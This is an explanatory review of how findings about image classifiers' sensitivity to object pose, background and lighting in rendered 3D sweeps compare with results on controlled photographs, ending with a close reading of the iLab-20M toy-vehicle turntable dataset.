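# Checking rendered viewpoint, background and lighting findings against controlled photographs

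## Why photographs are needed to check findings from rendered images

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label, such as "teapot" or "school bus". Many of the best-studied classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs whose standard version holds 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. ImageNet mostly shows objects in their usual surroundings and in a canonical pose, meaning the pose in which people usually photograph them. Researchers can easily test classifiers under other conditions with computer graphics. In a rendered sweep, a researcher renders a 3D model of an object hundreds or thousands of times while changing the pose, background or light, and records the label the classifier gives each image. In controlled capture, the photographic counterpart, a photographer takes pictures of real objects and sets or records the same conditions for every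 picture.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered a school bus and gave the images to Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google. It labelled the front view correctly but failed when they flipped the bus over. Across thirty objects, it was wrong on about 97% of the poses they sampled. Perhaps the classifier had learned little about how buses look when they aren't upright. But the renders also had simplified surfaces, a flat grey background and possibly an underside with little detail, so they can't show on their own whether the pose, the rendering or both caused the errors.

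Alcorn and colleagues knew of this "reality gap" and tried to bound it. The classifier scored 83.23% on upright renders, against 77.45% on ImageNet photographs. They also built 56 pairs, each with a web photograph of an object and a render of its 3D counterpart in nearly the same pose on the same background. The classifier's top label agreed in 71.43% of the pairs and differed in the other 16, even though the scenes were nearly the same. They then collected 150 photographs that the classifier had got wrong and rendered matching scenes. The classifier also got 98.3% of the renders wrong when the photograph looked unlike ImageNet, but it got about 45% right when the photograph looked ordinary. This is decent evidence that strange poses cause failures in photographs too, but it doesn't show how often, because the researchers began with photographs that the classifier had already got wrong.

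A good average on upright renders also doesn't mean that each object is rendered faithfully. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built *3DB*, software for running such sweeps, on the principle that findings should not depend on artifacts of the simulation. Their starting check shows how hard this is to achieve. The classifier ResNet-18 scored 100% on a rendered baseball in an easy pose, compared with 66% on ImageNet's baseball photographs. For the bowl, it scored 17.5% on the render and 84% on the photographs.

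Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) still make a good argument for rendering in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. A renderer can show the same object upright and turned, with no background, so that only the rotation can cause a difference in accuracy. People with unlimited time named 98.9% of the turned objects correctly in a two-choice test, and the model Gemini 1.5 Flash managed 97.7%, so the renders held enough information to identify the objects. The best of five conventional vision networks reached 70.1%, but nearly half of the turned poses had been chosen because another network had failed on them. This leaves open whether the same rotation would reduce those networks' accuracy as much in a photograph.

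### Factors, shortcuts and the rendering gap

A factor is one property of the scene that the experimenter varies, such as viewpoint, background or lighting. Viewpoint is the camera's position relative to the object. It is easily confused with object rotation, which is how the object itself is turned relative to gravity and its surroundings. Moving the camera around, above or below an upright bus leaves the wheels on the road. To photograph a bus lying on its roof, someone has to turn the bus, because holding the camera upside down also inverts the road and the sky. Turning an object under a fixed lamp also changes which of its faces the lamp reaches, whereas moving the camera around it does not.

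Whether the background turns with an object affects how well classifiers recognize it. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) compared renders in which only the object turned with renders in which the whole picture turned. Their weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, while the strongest did better when it turned with the object.

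A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means, such as water behind a boat. Accuracy can also drop for other reasons. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) separates coverage failures, where training lacked a condition, from reliance on a spurious cue. Sarkar planted one of each in a small classifier of drawn shapes. During training, horizontal position predicted the shape perfectly, and the shapes appeared in only a narrow band of orientations. He then measured how strongly the classifier's errors depended on each factor, using an F-statistic (the variation in error between the settings of a factor, divided by the variation within them). The F-statistic was 45.9 for orientation and 2.1 for position, the actual shortcut. These are toy data with known defects, but they show that a large drop may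 come only from missing poses. For example, a classifier may fail on overturned buses because its training data contained very few of them. The results also show that a real shortcut can have only a small measured effect.

The rendering gap is the difference in a model's behaviour between a render and a photograph of the same scene. Keeping the scene the same is hard, and most comparisons of real and synthetic images don't do it. In *What's in Common?* (2025), models that handle both text and images generally did worse on synthetic pictures than on real ones, but the synthetic pictures also had odder backgrounds and object sizes, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control. *4DCodeBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents reconstruct moving scenes, found that most models scored lower on real footage, so it isn't safe to assume the direction of the gap in advance.

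### Measuring sensitivity

Sensitivity here means the loss of accuracy when one factor changes and the others stay fixed or vary at random:

sensitivity = accuracy in the reference condition − accuracy in the changed condition

relative sensitivity = sensitivity ÷ accuracy in the reference condition

In a made-up example, a classifier scores 90% on renders of upright objects and 60% on renders of overturned ones. On photographs, its score falls from 70% to 55% with the same change. How well do the photographs confirm the finding from the renders?

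| Measure (all figures invented) | Renders | Photographs | Photographic effect as a share of the rendered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, upright to overturned | 90% to 60% | 70% to 55% | |
| Sensitivity | 30 points | 15 points | 50% |
| Relative sensitivity | 33% | 21% | 64% |
| Change in z-score | 1.03 | 0.40 | 39% |

The last row converts each percentage into a position on the normal curve, so a one-point change in accuracy counts for more near 100% than near 50%. Ollikka and colleagues note that this scale is preferred in signal detection theory because percentage accuracy is a non-linear index. They ran their own tests both ways and reached the same conclusions, but the choice of measure can change the result. If accuracy on the invented photographs were 50% upright and 25% overturned, their sensitivity would be 25 points, less than the renders' 30, but their relative sensitivity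 would be 50%, well above the renders' 33%. The rendered sweep would then exaggerate the sensitivity by the first measure and understate it by the second. A comparison therefore has to report the two accuracies behind each drop as well as the drop itself.

The original example also shows that a check on upright objects can miss an error in sensitivity. The renders score 20 points above the photographs when objects are upright, but only 5 points above when they are overturned. Sensitivity is the difference between the upright and overturned accuracies, so the rendered and photographic sensitivities differ by 15 points, the difference between those two gaps. If rendering shifts accuracy by the same amount in every pose, the shift cancels in the subtraction, and the rendered sensitivity is right even though every rendered score is wrong. If the shift depends on the pose, it does not cancel,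 and a test on upright renders can't reveal this because it measures only one of the two gaps.

### A finished model, or a restricted training set

Two quite different experiments can both be taken for a test of sensitivity to viewpoint. In one, the researcher takes a trained classifier and changes only the test images. The overturned bus is one example. Another is the main test in *ObjectNet* (2019), for which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected photographs of household objects in unusual positions and forbade users to train any model on them.

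In the other experiment, the researcher restricts the conditions in the training images and tests the resulting classifier. Borji, Izadi and Itti (2015), in *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object dataset?*, trained classifiers on photographs of toy vehicles in which a single factor varied, then tested them on web photographs. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations*, limited the number of views of each object. A stricter version leaves out a particular pairing of category and condition, called a held-out combination. For example, the training images might exclude buses seen from behind but include buses seen from other angles and rear views of other categories.

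A finished model's failure is evidence about that model and how it was trained. The same network design might easily learn to recognize overturned buses from a few thousand images of them. Experiments that restrict training data test what a learning method can infer from limited evidence, and a poor result may not apply to a commercial model trained on billions of images.

Rendering also affects the two experiments differently. For a classifier trained on photographs, every render already differs from the training images. In a restricted-training experiment, the researcher can train and test on renders, then repeat both steps with photographs, so the medium stays the same within each run. Training on renders and testing on photographs would mix the effect of the missing condition with that of the change of medium. In *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019),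 which introduced the MPI3D images, the change of medium alone hurt every method tried. Checking a sweep of a finished model therefore requires testing a finished model on photographs, preferably the same model.

### Ways of capturing a factor in photographs

The most precisely controlled photographs are taken with mechanical rigs. For iLab-20M, Borji and colleagues photographed toys on a turntable under an arch of cameras, with controlled lighting. For MPI3D, a robot arm moved 3D-printed objects inside a closed cage, and the team then made a realistic and a simplified rendering of every combination of conditions. Such rigs control nearly everything, but their shape limits the poses they can capture. Wang and colleagues note that a turntable gives no view from below.

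In Toybox, a person wearing a camera turns each object by hand through two full revolutions in about twenty seconds, at a roughly constant speed, so the angle can be estimated from the time in the video. The object turns about 36 degrees a second, so if the turning runs half a second ahead or behind, the estimate is off by about 18 degrees. The hand also always covers part of the object.

In walk-around video, the object stays still and the person filming moves. Common Objects in 3D (CO3D), a large collection of such video, has already produced one misleading comparison with rendered images. Abbas and Deny tested the same set of networks on both. Accuracy fell by 29.5% on average on rendered unusual poses, but on CO3D frames it was only 5.2% lower than on a set of ordinary photographs. That difference can't simply be attributed to rendering, because the rendered images rotated the object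 while the CO3D frames changed the viewpoint. Abbas and Deny suggest that people walking round an object do not reach all the views a renderer can.

For ObjectNet, people took photographs at home, following instructions that gave a randomly chosen rotation, viewpoint and room for each picture. Random assignment keeps the other factors from correlating with the one under study, at least on average, though it does not hold them fixed. For *CURE-OR*, Temel, Lee and AlRegib (2018) staged the photographs themselves, using five devices to photograph the same 100 objects in five orientations against five backgrounds.

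| Kind of capture | Set or held fixed | Estimated or free to vary | Hard to reach | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turntable or robot rig | Object, camera, turn, background, lamps | Very little | The underside, on a turntable; large objects | iLab-20M, MPI3D |
| Hand-held rotation | Object, axis of rotation, plain wall behind | Exact angle, cover by the hand, light between recordings | Large objects | Toybox |
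| Walk-around video | Object, its resting pose, the room | Camera path, and with it the part of the room behind the object | Overturned poses, the underside | CO3D |
| Staged photographs | Rotation, viewpoint and background, as assigned | In homes: light, clutter and the individual object | Poses the object will not hold; heavy or fixed objects | ObjectNet, CURE-OR |

In the walk-around row, the background behind the object changes as the camera moves. If accuracy drops when the camera reaches the far side of a chair, the cause may be the chair's back or the window beyond it.

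### Agreement in direction, order and size

A photographic result can match a rendered one more or less strictly. Agreement in direction requires only that the effect have the same sign, as when overturning the object lowers accuracy in both. Agreement in order requires the same ranking of factors, poses or models. Agreement in size requires the same magnitude on a stated measure. The results for the invented classifier above agree in direction but not in size. They involve only one factor, so there is no order to compare. If dimmer light also lowered accuracy by 5 points on renders and 4 on photographs, pose would have a larger effect than light in both. The rendered sweep would then correctly identify the more important factor but show twice the accuracy loss from it that the photographs do.

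Robotics has two examples of simulated and physical tests agreeing in order. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) reports that changes of camera pose and table texture made robot controllers perform much worse both in simulation and in reality, while changes of lighting had little effect in either. This agreement on the order of factors is the most useful kind for someone deciding what to fix. In *RoboLab* (2026), the ranking of controllers in simulation matched a physical benchmark exactly (a rank correlation of 1.00), while the scores themselves correlated at 0.68. The sizes of the scores can't be compared, because the physical benchmark uses Elo ratings and the simulation uses success rates.

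The ranking of models can also stay the same while the gaps between their scores change. In 4DCodeBench, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.90 to 0.88 on synthetic scenes and by 0.85 to 0.78 on real ones. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) also found the same ranking on synthetic street scenes and photographs, but models agreed with people less on the synthetic scenes, though the two sets showed different streets.

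The size of an effect is hardest to establish, partly because there are too few images. Suppose the earlier invented figures came from 100 independent images in each of the four conditions. The 15-point drop in photographs would have a 95% margin of about 13 points, which is small enough to establish the direction of the effect. The difference between the rendered and photographic drops is also 15 points, but its margin would be about 17, so a rendered sweep that doubles the true effect would be statistically indistinguishable from an accurate one. If many of the images were frames of the same few objects, they would not be independent, and the margins would be wider.

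### Photographs have faults of their own

A photograph shows a real surface, but the object may be a toy, and some of the conditions may be added in software. The vehicles in iLab-20M are miniature toys on printed satellite images at a scale of 1:160, and Borji and colleagues call the dataset synthetic. When they trained a simple classifier on web photographs of boats, tanks, buses and trains, it scored 96.48% on other web photographs and 55.6% on the toys, where guessing would give 25%. Toybox also uses toys and models for its animals and vehicles. In CURE-OR, the cameras, orientations and backgrounds are real, but the blur, bad exposure and lens dirt are simulated in software.

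Objects are posed less exactly in photographs than in renders. Barbu and colleagues found that their workers could place an object to within around 20 degrees. Some kinds of object are also easier to turn than others, so pose remains partly tied to category even after random assignment. Alcorn and colleagues report that changing the pitch by about 8 degrees could be enough to turn a correct answer on a render into a wrong one. Photographs with poses that are off by 20 degrees can test whether overturned objects cause errors, but they are too imprecise to test a claim about 8 degrees.

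A rendered sweep and a photographic dataset may also disagree because they cover different objects, such as traffic vehicles in one and kitchenware in the other. Toybox has 12 categories and ObjectNet has 313, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet. ObjectNet's categories are all things that a person can pick up indoors, so they exclude school buses.

The cleanest remedy is to photograph and render the same object in the same pose, light and setting, as in the MPI3D dataset. This approach limited the variety of objects in the dataset, which are cubes, cones and other plain solids on the end of a robot arm.

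## What rendered sweeps reported about pose, background and lighting

*What Do Deep CNNs Learn About Objects?* (2015) used 3D models to vary the pose, texture and background in a network's rendered training images. It concluded that a well-known network from 2012 was invariant to these factors once it had been fine-tuned on photographs to detect a set of categories. Three years later, Alcorn and colleagues reported almost the opposite, but they varied the test images given to an already trained classifier, not its training images. Most later sweeps followed their design.

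### What the 97% figure measures

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that Inception-v3 recognized with high confidence in ordinary poses. Twenty were vehicles, and most of the others were things found near a road. They then placed each object in random poses defined by six parameters: three angles of rotation, horizontal and vertical position, and distance from the camera. For the median object, the classifier was right on 3.09% of the images, an error rate of about 97%.

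The 97% figure reflects the effects of distance and position as well as rotation. When the researchers checked upright objects, the camera was 4, 6 or 8 units away. In the random search, the depth varied over 28 units, and the correct answers clustered near the camera. Some of the failures probably occurred because distant objects looked small.

Another of their tests changed one parameter at a time. They took 100 poses of each object that the classifier had got right, resampled one parameter 100 times and counted the errors. The typical error rate was 83% for pitch, 81% for roll, 69% for yaw (turning the object about its vertical axis), 81% for distance, 42% for horizontal shifts and 49% for vertical shifts. The starting poses came from the random search, not the canonical pose, so even these rates do not measure how much accuracy falls when an upright object is turned.

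The failures also transferred to other networks. Alcorn and colleagues selected 1,350 poses per object that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence. The median error on these poses was 99.9% for AlexNet and 99.4% for ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet. The AlexNet result is weak evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of randomly posed renders of the same objects.

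The result for YOLOv3 is more informative because it has a better comparison. YOLOv3 is an object detector trained on a different collection of photographs. On the 13 objects that suited the test, it failed on 75.5% of the renders that Inception-v3 got wrong, but on only about 19% of those that Inception-v3 got right with high confidence.

Adding misclassified poses to AlexNet's training images cut its error on random poses of the 30 objects used in that training from 99.67% to 6.7%. Its error was still 89.2% on seven other objects from the same categories.

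### Rotation about one axis

Abbas and Deny isolated rotation much better. They started with about thirty 3D models and kept the 17 that ResNet-50 classified with over 90% accuracy within 10° of upright. They kept each object at a fixed size and turned it in 2° steps about one axis at a time, against a grey background and two photographs of suitable settings. They left out rotations that give ordinary views, such as turning a truck about its vertical axis.

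All 38 networks did worse on the turned objects. The average loss was 29.5 points, ranging from 14.5 for the best network to 45.5 for the worst. Accuracy was lowest at 90°, and most networks did slightly better on rotation in the plane of the picture than on rotation that brought other sides of the object into view.

These losses are far smaller than 97%, and much of the difference probably comes from how many things changed at once. When Abbas and Deny turned objects about all three axes together, accuracy fell by a further 6 to 16.5 points. When they shrank the objects as well, the total loss was between 24.5 and 78.2 points. A simple rule predicted most networks' results:

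accuracy when turned and shrunk = accuracy when turned × accuracy when shrunk

For example, a network that recognizes 60% of turned objects and 50% of shrunken ones should recognize 30% of objects that are both. Accuracy should therefore fall more on a photographic dataset in which pose, distance and clutter all vary than on one in which only pose varies, even if rendering makes no difference.

Both teams kept only objects that a classifier recognized when upright, so their results apply to objects it classifies well. Accuracy on a photographic dataset without this filter starts lower, so it can fall by fewer points. A fair comparison would include only photographed objects that the model recognizes in their canonical pose.

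In the follow-up with human participants, Ollikka and colleagues used 51 objects in a two-choice test, so guessing would score 50%. Five vision networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on turned ones. They scored between 91.1% and 100% on objects within 10° of upright, which rules out a general failure on renders but not a rendering error that appears only in unusual poses.

The 67.1% is also somewhat too low, because the images included many poses that EfficientNet, the network used to choose them, had got wrong. The networks averaged 54.2% on those poses and 80.0% on the rest. Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%, and weighting the two scores by that rate gives about 76%. The loss from turning would then be about 23 points instead of 32.

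People also found the turned objects hard when they had only 40 milliseconds to look, scoring 69.8% on them compared with 90.2% on upright objects. Some of the difficulty probably comes from the views themselves.

### Backgrounds that help and backgrounds that hurt

Leclerc and colleagues used 3DB to run the best-known rendered test of backgrounds. They had 408 panoramic environments and 3D models from 16 ImageNet categories, and they placed all the objects, in random poses and sizes, in 20 of the environments. They tested one network, a ResNet-18 with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Its average accuracy was five times lower on a background called "gray pier" than on "factory yard". The orange and the lemon were much more sensitive to the background than the tennis ball was.

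The factor of five compares the two extremes out of 20 backgrounds, so it overstates the effect of a typical change of background. It also includes an effect of lighting, because 3DB uses each panorama to light the object. Moving a lemon from the yard to the pier changes both the background and the light on the lemon. Photographing a real lemon in different places has the same problem, which a photographer can avoid by swapping printed backdrops under fixed lamps.

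The coffee mug was the only object rendered in all 408 environments. The classifier did best in environments with tags such as "skies", "field" and "mountain", and worst in those with "indoor", "city" and "building". If it had used a mug's usual surroundings as a shortcut, it should have done best indoors. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that clutter is the reason, since accuracy was lower on backgrounds with more edges. This is plausible, but the mug was a poor choice of object because the classifier recognized it only 13.4% of the time in an easy pose on plain white, compared with 42% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs.

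3DB's results on orientation also varied by object. Turning a ball made little difference, while accuracy on the drill varied widely. The mug was harder to recognize when its inside was visible. Its predicted label often changed with the liquid in it, and stayed the same across all the liquids for only 20.7% of the viewpoints. A photographic test of viewpoint should therefore keep a container's contents the same, because the effect of different contents could be mistaken for an effect of camera angle.

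Abbas and Deny found that replacing the natural backgrounds behind turned objects with plain grey made most networks perform worse but the strongest ones perform better. Their explanation is that weaker networks use the upright scenery as a clue, while the mismatch between upright scenery and a turned object interferes with recognition in the stronger ones. A photographic test that uses only one network could find either effect, depending on the network.

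The choice of training backgrounds also affects accuracy. In *PUG* (2023), researchers at Meta used a game engine to render 70 animals on 64 backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds correctly classified over 99% of its training images, but 80% of the images with the other 14 backgrounds. With 30 training backgrounds, it did much worse on the remaining 34.

### Rebuilding 3DB's scenes in a real room

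Leclerc and colleagues checked some of their results with photographs. They rendered objects in many positions and orientations in a 3D model of a real studio. For each object, they picked five scenes that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it got wrong. They rebuilt these scenes in the studio, using a phone app to line up the objects, and photographed them. The classifier was right on both the render and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. Agreement was higher for the bowl, mug and sandal than for the metallic hammer and drill.

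If the results on the photographs were unrelated to those on the renders, the two would have agreed about half the time, because half of the chosen renders were failures. The 85% agreement is therefore good evidence that many individual failures carry over to real scenes. It doesn't measure how common such failures are, because the researchers chose the proportion of failures. All the scenes were in one room, so the claims about backgrounds remain untested.

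The 85% does allow a rough estimate of how much a rendered sweep might exaggerate. Let *a* be the accuracy on renders, *p* the share of correctly classified renders whose photographs the classifier also gets right, and *n* the share of misclassified renders whose photographs it also gets wrong. Then:

photographic accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *n*) × (1 − *a*)

If *p* and *n* are the same in two conditions, subtracting one accuracy from the other gives:

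photographic sensitivity = (*p* + *n* − 1) × rendered sensitivity

With equal numbers of successes and failures, the 85% agreement is the average of *p* and *n*, so *p* + *n* is 1.7 and the multiplier is 0.7. A 30-point drop on renders would then correspond to a 21-point drop on photographs. But the weaker agreement for metallic objects suggests that *p* and *n* vary between objects, and they may also vary between poses.

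### How pose compares with other factors

To learn which factor matters most, researchers need to vary several in the same set of images. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, rendered 50 objects in each of 54 categories and changed one factor at a time. They further trained 11 pretrained models on renders in which every factor kept its usual value. In one version they trained only a new final layer, and in the other they fine-tuned the whole network. On new objects in the usual conditions, accuracy averaged 72.3% for the first version and 82.7% for the second.

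| Factor changed | Average loss, new final layer (points) | Average loss, whole network (points) | Range across models, whole network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.0 | 50.0 | 46.4 to 56.4 |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 | 9.8 to 44.7 |
| Size | 22.7 | 20.2 | 16.5 to 24.7 |
| Position | 5.8 | 6.4 | 2.8 to 17.7 |
| Colour of the light | 2.1 | 3.2 | 0.2 to 14.6 |

Pose caused the largest loss in every model. Background and size caused similar losses, and which of the two was larger varied by model. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models cope with changes of position and colour because ordinary training already includes shifted and recoloured pictures, but shifting or recolouring a picture can't show an object's other sides.

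These models were both trained and tested on renders, so the switch from photographs to renders can't explain the losses. But the extra training showed them only upright objects, which may have made them more sensitive to pose than the original models. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had comparable losses when tested without any further training, which partly answers this concern.

*PUG* also describes a test set for trained ImageNet classifiers, with 724 3D models from 151 categories. The researchers used the same yaw and roll angles for the camera and the object, so the effects of viewpoint and object rotation can be compared. For yaw, the two accuracies were within 2 points of each other for all 11 classifiers. For roll, every classifier was less accurate when the object turned than when the camera did, by between 1 and 11 points. This may be because the rest of the scene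 stayed upright, or because rolling an object about its own axis can bring other sides into view.

### The thin evidence on lighting

Alcorn and colleagues rendered their random poses under bright, medium and dark white light. For the median object, the largest difference in accuracy between any two settings was 2.29 percentage points. But the median accuracy was only 3.09%, so dimmer light could hardly have reduced it by more. Alcorn and colleagues reasonably concluded only that the poses remained difficult in any light. The test provides little evidence about how much lighting matters for an upright object that the classifier normally recognizes.

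The small losses that Ibrahim and colleagues reported are better evidence because their models started from a high accuracy. However, they changed only the colour of the light, and one model, a masked autoencoder (trained to fill in missing parts of pictures), lost 14.6 points after fine-tuning.

In *PUG*, accuracy under different lights was between 3.3% and 19.1%, lower than for any other factor, including background at 20.5% to 42.0%. This seems to conflict with the other findings, but the researchers varied the light only in an opera house, while they varied pose and size on a plain salt flat. They also used strong colours such as pure red, green and blue. Without a separate score for white light in the opera house, readers can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the coloured light and how much from the building.

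Other studies change the light without measuring its effect separately. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) lit 92 object models with 27 panoramas, mainly to add variety while it changed other factors. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) drew training and test images from the same range of cameras and lights, and still found errors after subtle changes of perspective and lighting. This suggests that training across a range of conditions does not remove every failure within that range, but the result does not separate the effect of lighting from that of the camera.

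"Lighting" also covers several things. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a simulated test for robot controllers, separately varies the light's colour and direction, the strength of highlights and whether objects cast shadows. Alcorn and colleagues changed only brightness, while Ibrahim and colleagues and the Meta researchers changed only colour. None of these three groups moved the light, so we can't use their results to predict what happens when a photographer lights an object from the side.

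### Larger training sets and newer models

Several studies found that models trained on more data are less sensitive to pose, background and lighting. In Abbas and Deny's sweep, a network trained on 300 million images had the smallest loss. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller losses on average in models pretrained on 14 million images than in those pretrained on 1.2 million.

*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same trend with images made from photographs. The researchers cut 614 objects out of photographs and pasted them onto 867 backgrounds at different sizes, positions and angles. As the pretraining set grew, the networks became less sensitive to all three. These images show real surfaces, which makes them a useful partial check on renders, but a cut-out can rotate only in the plane of the picture, so it can't show another side of the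 object. Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *SI-Score*, used the same collection and warned that synthetic images could still introduce confounding factors. They therefore compared models with each other instead of relying on absolute scores.

More training data does not reliably help. In *PUG*'s test, a network pretrained on 300 million images scored 20.5% on changes of background, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and was only slightly better on yaw. *PUG* also found no significant relationship between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy on the paper's renders.

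The largest improvement appeared in some models that handle both text and images. On turned objects, Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people in tests by Ollikka and colleagues, while GPT-4o scored 84.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5%. All three scored at least 94% on upright objects. Seeing the two possible answers before deciding may have helped these models. Their makers have since replaced all three, and the successors may do better, but Gemini's score was already so high that this test could show little further improvement.

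Newer rendered tests use far more objects. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025), which evaluates a method meant to convert unusual views into familiar ones before classification, has a test set of 14,789 3D objects, compared with Abbas and Deny's 17. The renders show objects only from the side or from above, so the set tests changes of viewpoint but not overturned objects. The researchers also removed objects that the classifier got right in fewer than 10% of renders, so the results again apply only to objects it can recognize at least sometimes.

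### Claims that photographs could contradict

1. **Loss from turning.** Turning an object out of its canonical pose, at the same size and on the same background, costs a conventional classifier about 15 to 45 points. If photographs of objects that the classifier recognizes upright show no loss, the claim is wrong in direction. If the average loss is only a few points, it is wrong in size.
2. **Worst angle.** Accuracy is lower for objects turned by 90° to show another side than for objects turned by 180°.
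3. **Object or camera.** Rolling an object in an upright scene lowers accuracy more than rolling the camera by the same angle. Turning either of them about the vertical axis has about the same effect.
4. **Shape.** Orientation matters little for balls and a great deal for uneven objects such as drills. Similar losses for both would contradict this.
5. **Clutter.** A classifier recognizes the same object less often on a cluttered background than on a clean one, even when the cluttered background is the object's usual setting.
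6. **Weak and strong networks.** Replacing a natural background with a plain one makes weak networks worse at recognizing turned objects and the strongest networks better.
7. **Order of factors.** Pose matters more than background, and background more than the colour of the light. A photographic dataset that varies all three could reverse this order.
8. **Light.** Changing the colour of the light costs most classifiers less than 5 points. The sweeps support no such figure for its direction or for shadows.
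9. **Training data.** Models trained on more images lose less accuracy when objects are turned, and the best models that handle text and images lose almost none.
10. **Transfer between objects.** Training on unusual poses of some objects does little for other objects in the same category.

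## iLab-20M, toy vehicles photographed on a turntable

The main rendered tests of lighting changed its brightness or colour but not its direction. iLab-20M, a collection of almost 22 million photographs of toy vehicles, varies the direction of the light as well as the viewpoint and background, all on the same real objects. Borji, Izadi and Itti (2016) presented the collection in *iLab-20M*, a revised version of their 2015 paper. In their experiments, they studied what a network's features contain and which photographs make good training data. They did not measure the sensitivity of a finished classifier, but researchers could use the same photographs to do so.

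### The rig and the photographs

Each toy stood on a motorized plate 14 inches across, under a semicircular arch that held 11 webcams. The plate stopped at 8 positions, 45 degrees apart. Four LED bulbs stood at the corners, and the team photographed each toy with all four on and with each one on alone, which makes 5 lighting conditions. Each camera also used 3 focus settings. For one toy on one background, this gives:

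11 cameras × 8 turntable positions × 5 lighting conditions × 3 focus settings = 1,320 photographs

The toys are mostly Micro Machines, small but detailed vehicles, in 15 categories that range from boats and buses to UFOs. The paper's text gives 704 toys, but the counts in its table add up to 718, which is also the number used in *Learning Visual Variation for Object Recognition* (Leksut, Zhao and Itti, 2020). The team photographed each toy on at least 14 backgrounds, and about 23 on average, chosen from 125 printed satellite images and 7 plain coloured sheets.

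The toy is upright in all 88 combinations of camera and turntable position, so the photographs can test rendered findings about viewpoint but not the finding that classifiers fail on overturned objects. The 2016 paper calls the camera positions azimuths (directions around the object), while the 2015 version calls them elevations. Elevation is the better word for cameras on an arch over a turntable, and the dataset's project page, *Visual Variation Learning for Object Recognition*, lists 11 elevations and 8 azimuths. The printed sheet appears to turn with the toy. In *Zero-shot Synthesis with Group-Supervised Learning*, Ge, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2020) trained a network to generate new views from data that included these photographs, and it turned the scene together with the object. Rotating the turntable is therefore much like walking around the toy, except that the lamps stay where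 they are.

The lighting conditions differ mainly in the direction of the light, which moves the shadows. Brightness and colour stay nearly constant because the team fixed the white balance and raised the cameras' exposure setting from 125 to 450 when only one bulb was on. The higher setting should roughly make up for the three unlit bulbs.

A more serious limitation is that the team matched the satellite background images to the vehicles, so cars stand on roads, trains on tracks and boats on water. A classifier could recognize boats by the blue water, and there are no photographs of a boat on a road to test for this. However, the team also photographed every toy on all seven plain sheets, which removes the cue.

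Borji and colleagues call these photographs "synthetic", by which they seem to mean staged. Every picture came from a real camera, so rendering cannot explain any difference they found.

Turntable photography of objects is older than iLab-20M. COIL-100 shows 100 objects at every 5 degrees of a full turn, which is fine enough that labelling each picture by its most similar stored picture works almost perfectly, according to *Learning View Generalization Functions* (2007). ALOI has 1,000 objects and varies light direction, light colour and view in separate series, according to *Hallucinating optimal high-dimensional subspaces* (2014). NORB varies lighting and view together, but for only 50 toys, all painted uniformly and photographed in grey on blank backgrounds. Its small version has 6 lighting conditions, 9 elevations and 18 azimuths, and *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024)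 uses it to test networks in darker and brighter light than they had in training. Borji and colleagues built iLab-20M to combine this kind of control with many toys per category and printed backgrounds.

### Reading the conditions from a network's features

The first experiment used AlexNet, a 2012 network, already trained on ImageNet. Its five convolutional layers respond to local patterns in a picture, and its fully connected layers then combine those responses into a label. Borji and colleagues recorded the network's activity at the end of the convolutional layers and again just before the label. On each recording, they trained separate linear classifiers to identify the vehicle (boat, bus, tank or UFO) and the lighting condition, turntable position or camera. Classifiers trained on either recording identified the vehicle well, but those trained on the earlier one were better at identifying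 the conditions.

The classifiers identified the correct lighting condition out of 5 in 100% of cases, the correct turntable position out of 4 in 62%, and the correct camera out of 6 in 77%. After normalizing accuracy to chance, Borji and colleagues concluded that camera view "has the most complex structure". They say this is because moving the camera changes the object's visible shape, whereas moving the light does not.

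Their own figures contradict this. A standard correction for guessing is:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate)

In the 2015 version, the two accuracies were the other way round, with 77% for turntable position and 62% for camera. Borji and colleagues did not give the number of possibilities in that version, so the table assumes the same numbers as in 2016.

| Version | Factor | Accuracy | Guessing rate | Corrected accuracy | Accuracy ÷ guessing rate |
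|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Turntable position | 62% | 25% | 49% | 2.5 |
| 2016 | Camera | 77% | 17% | 72% | 4.6 |
| 2015 | Turntable position | 77% | 25% | 69% | 3.1 |
| 2015 | Camera | 62% | 17% | 54% | 3.7 |

With the 2016 figures, turntable position is harder to identify than the camera by every measure. The camera is harder to identify by raw and corrected accuracy with the 2015 figures, but not when accuracy is divided by the guessing rate. The conclusion about camera view was already in the 2015 version, where it matched the raw accuracies. The remark about chance first appears in 2016. Perhaps the researchers corrected the figures and tried to keep the conclusion, or mixed up the figures while revising the paper.

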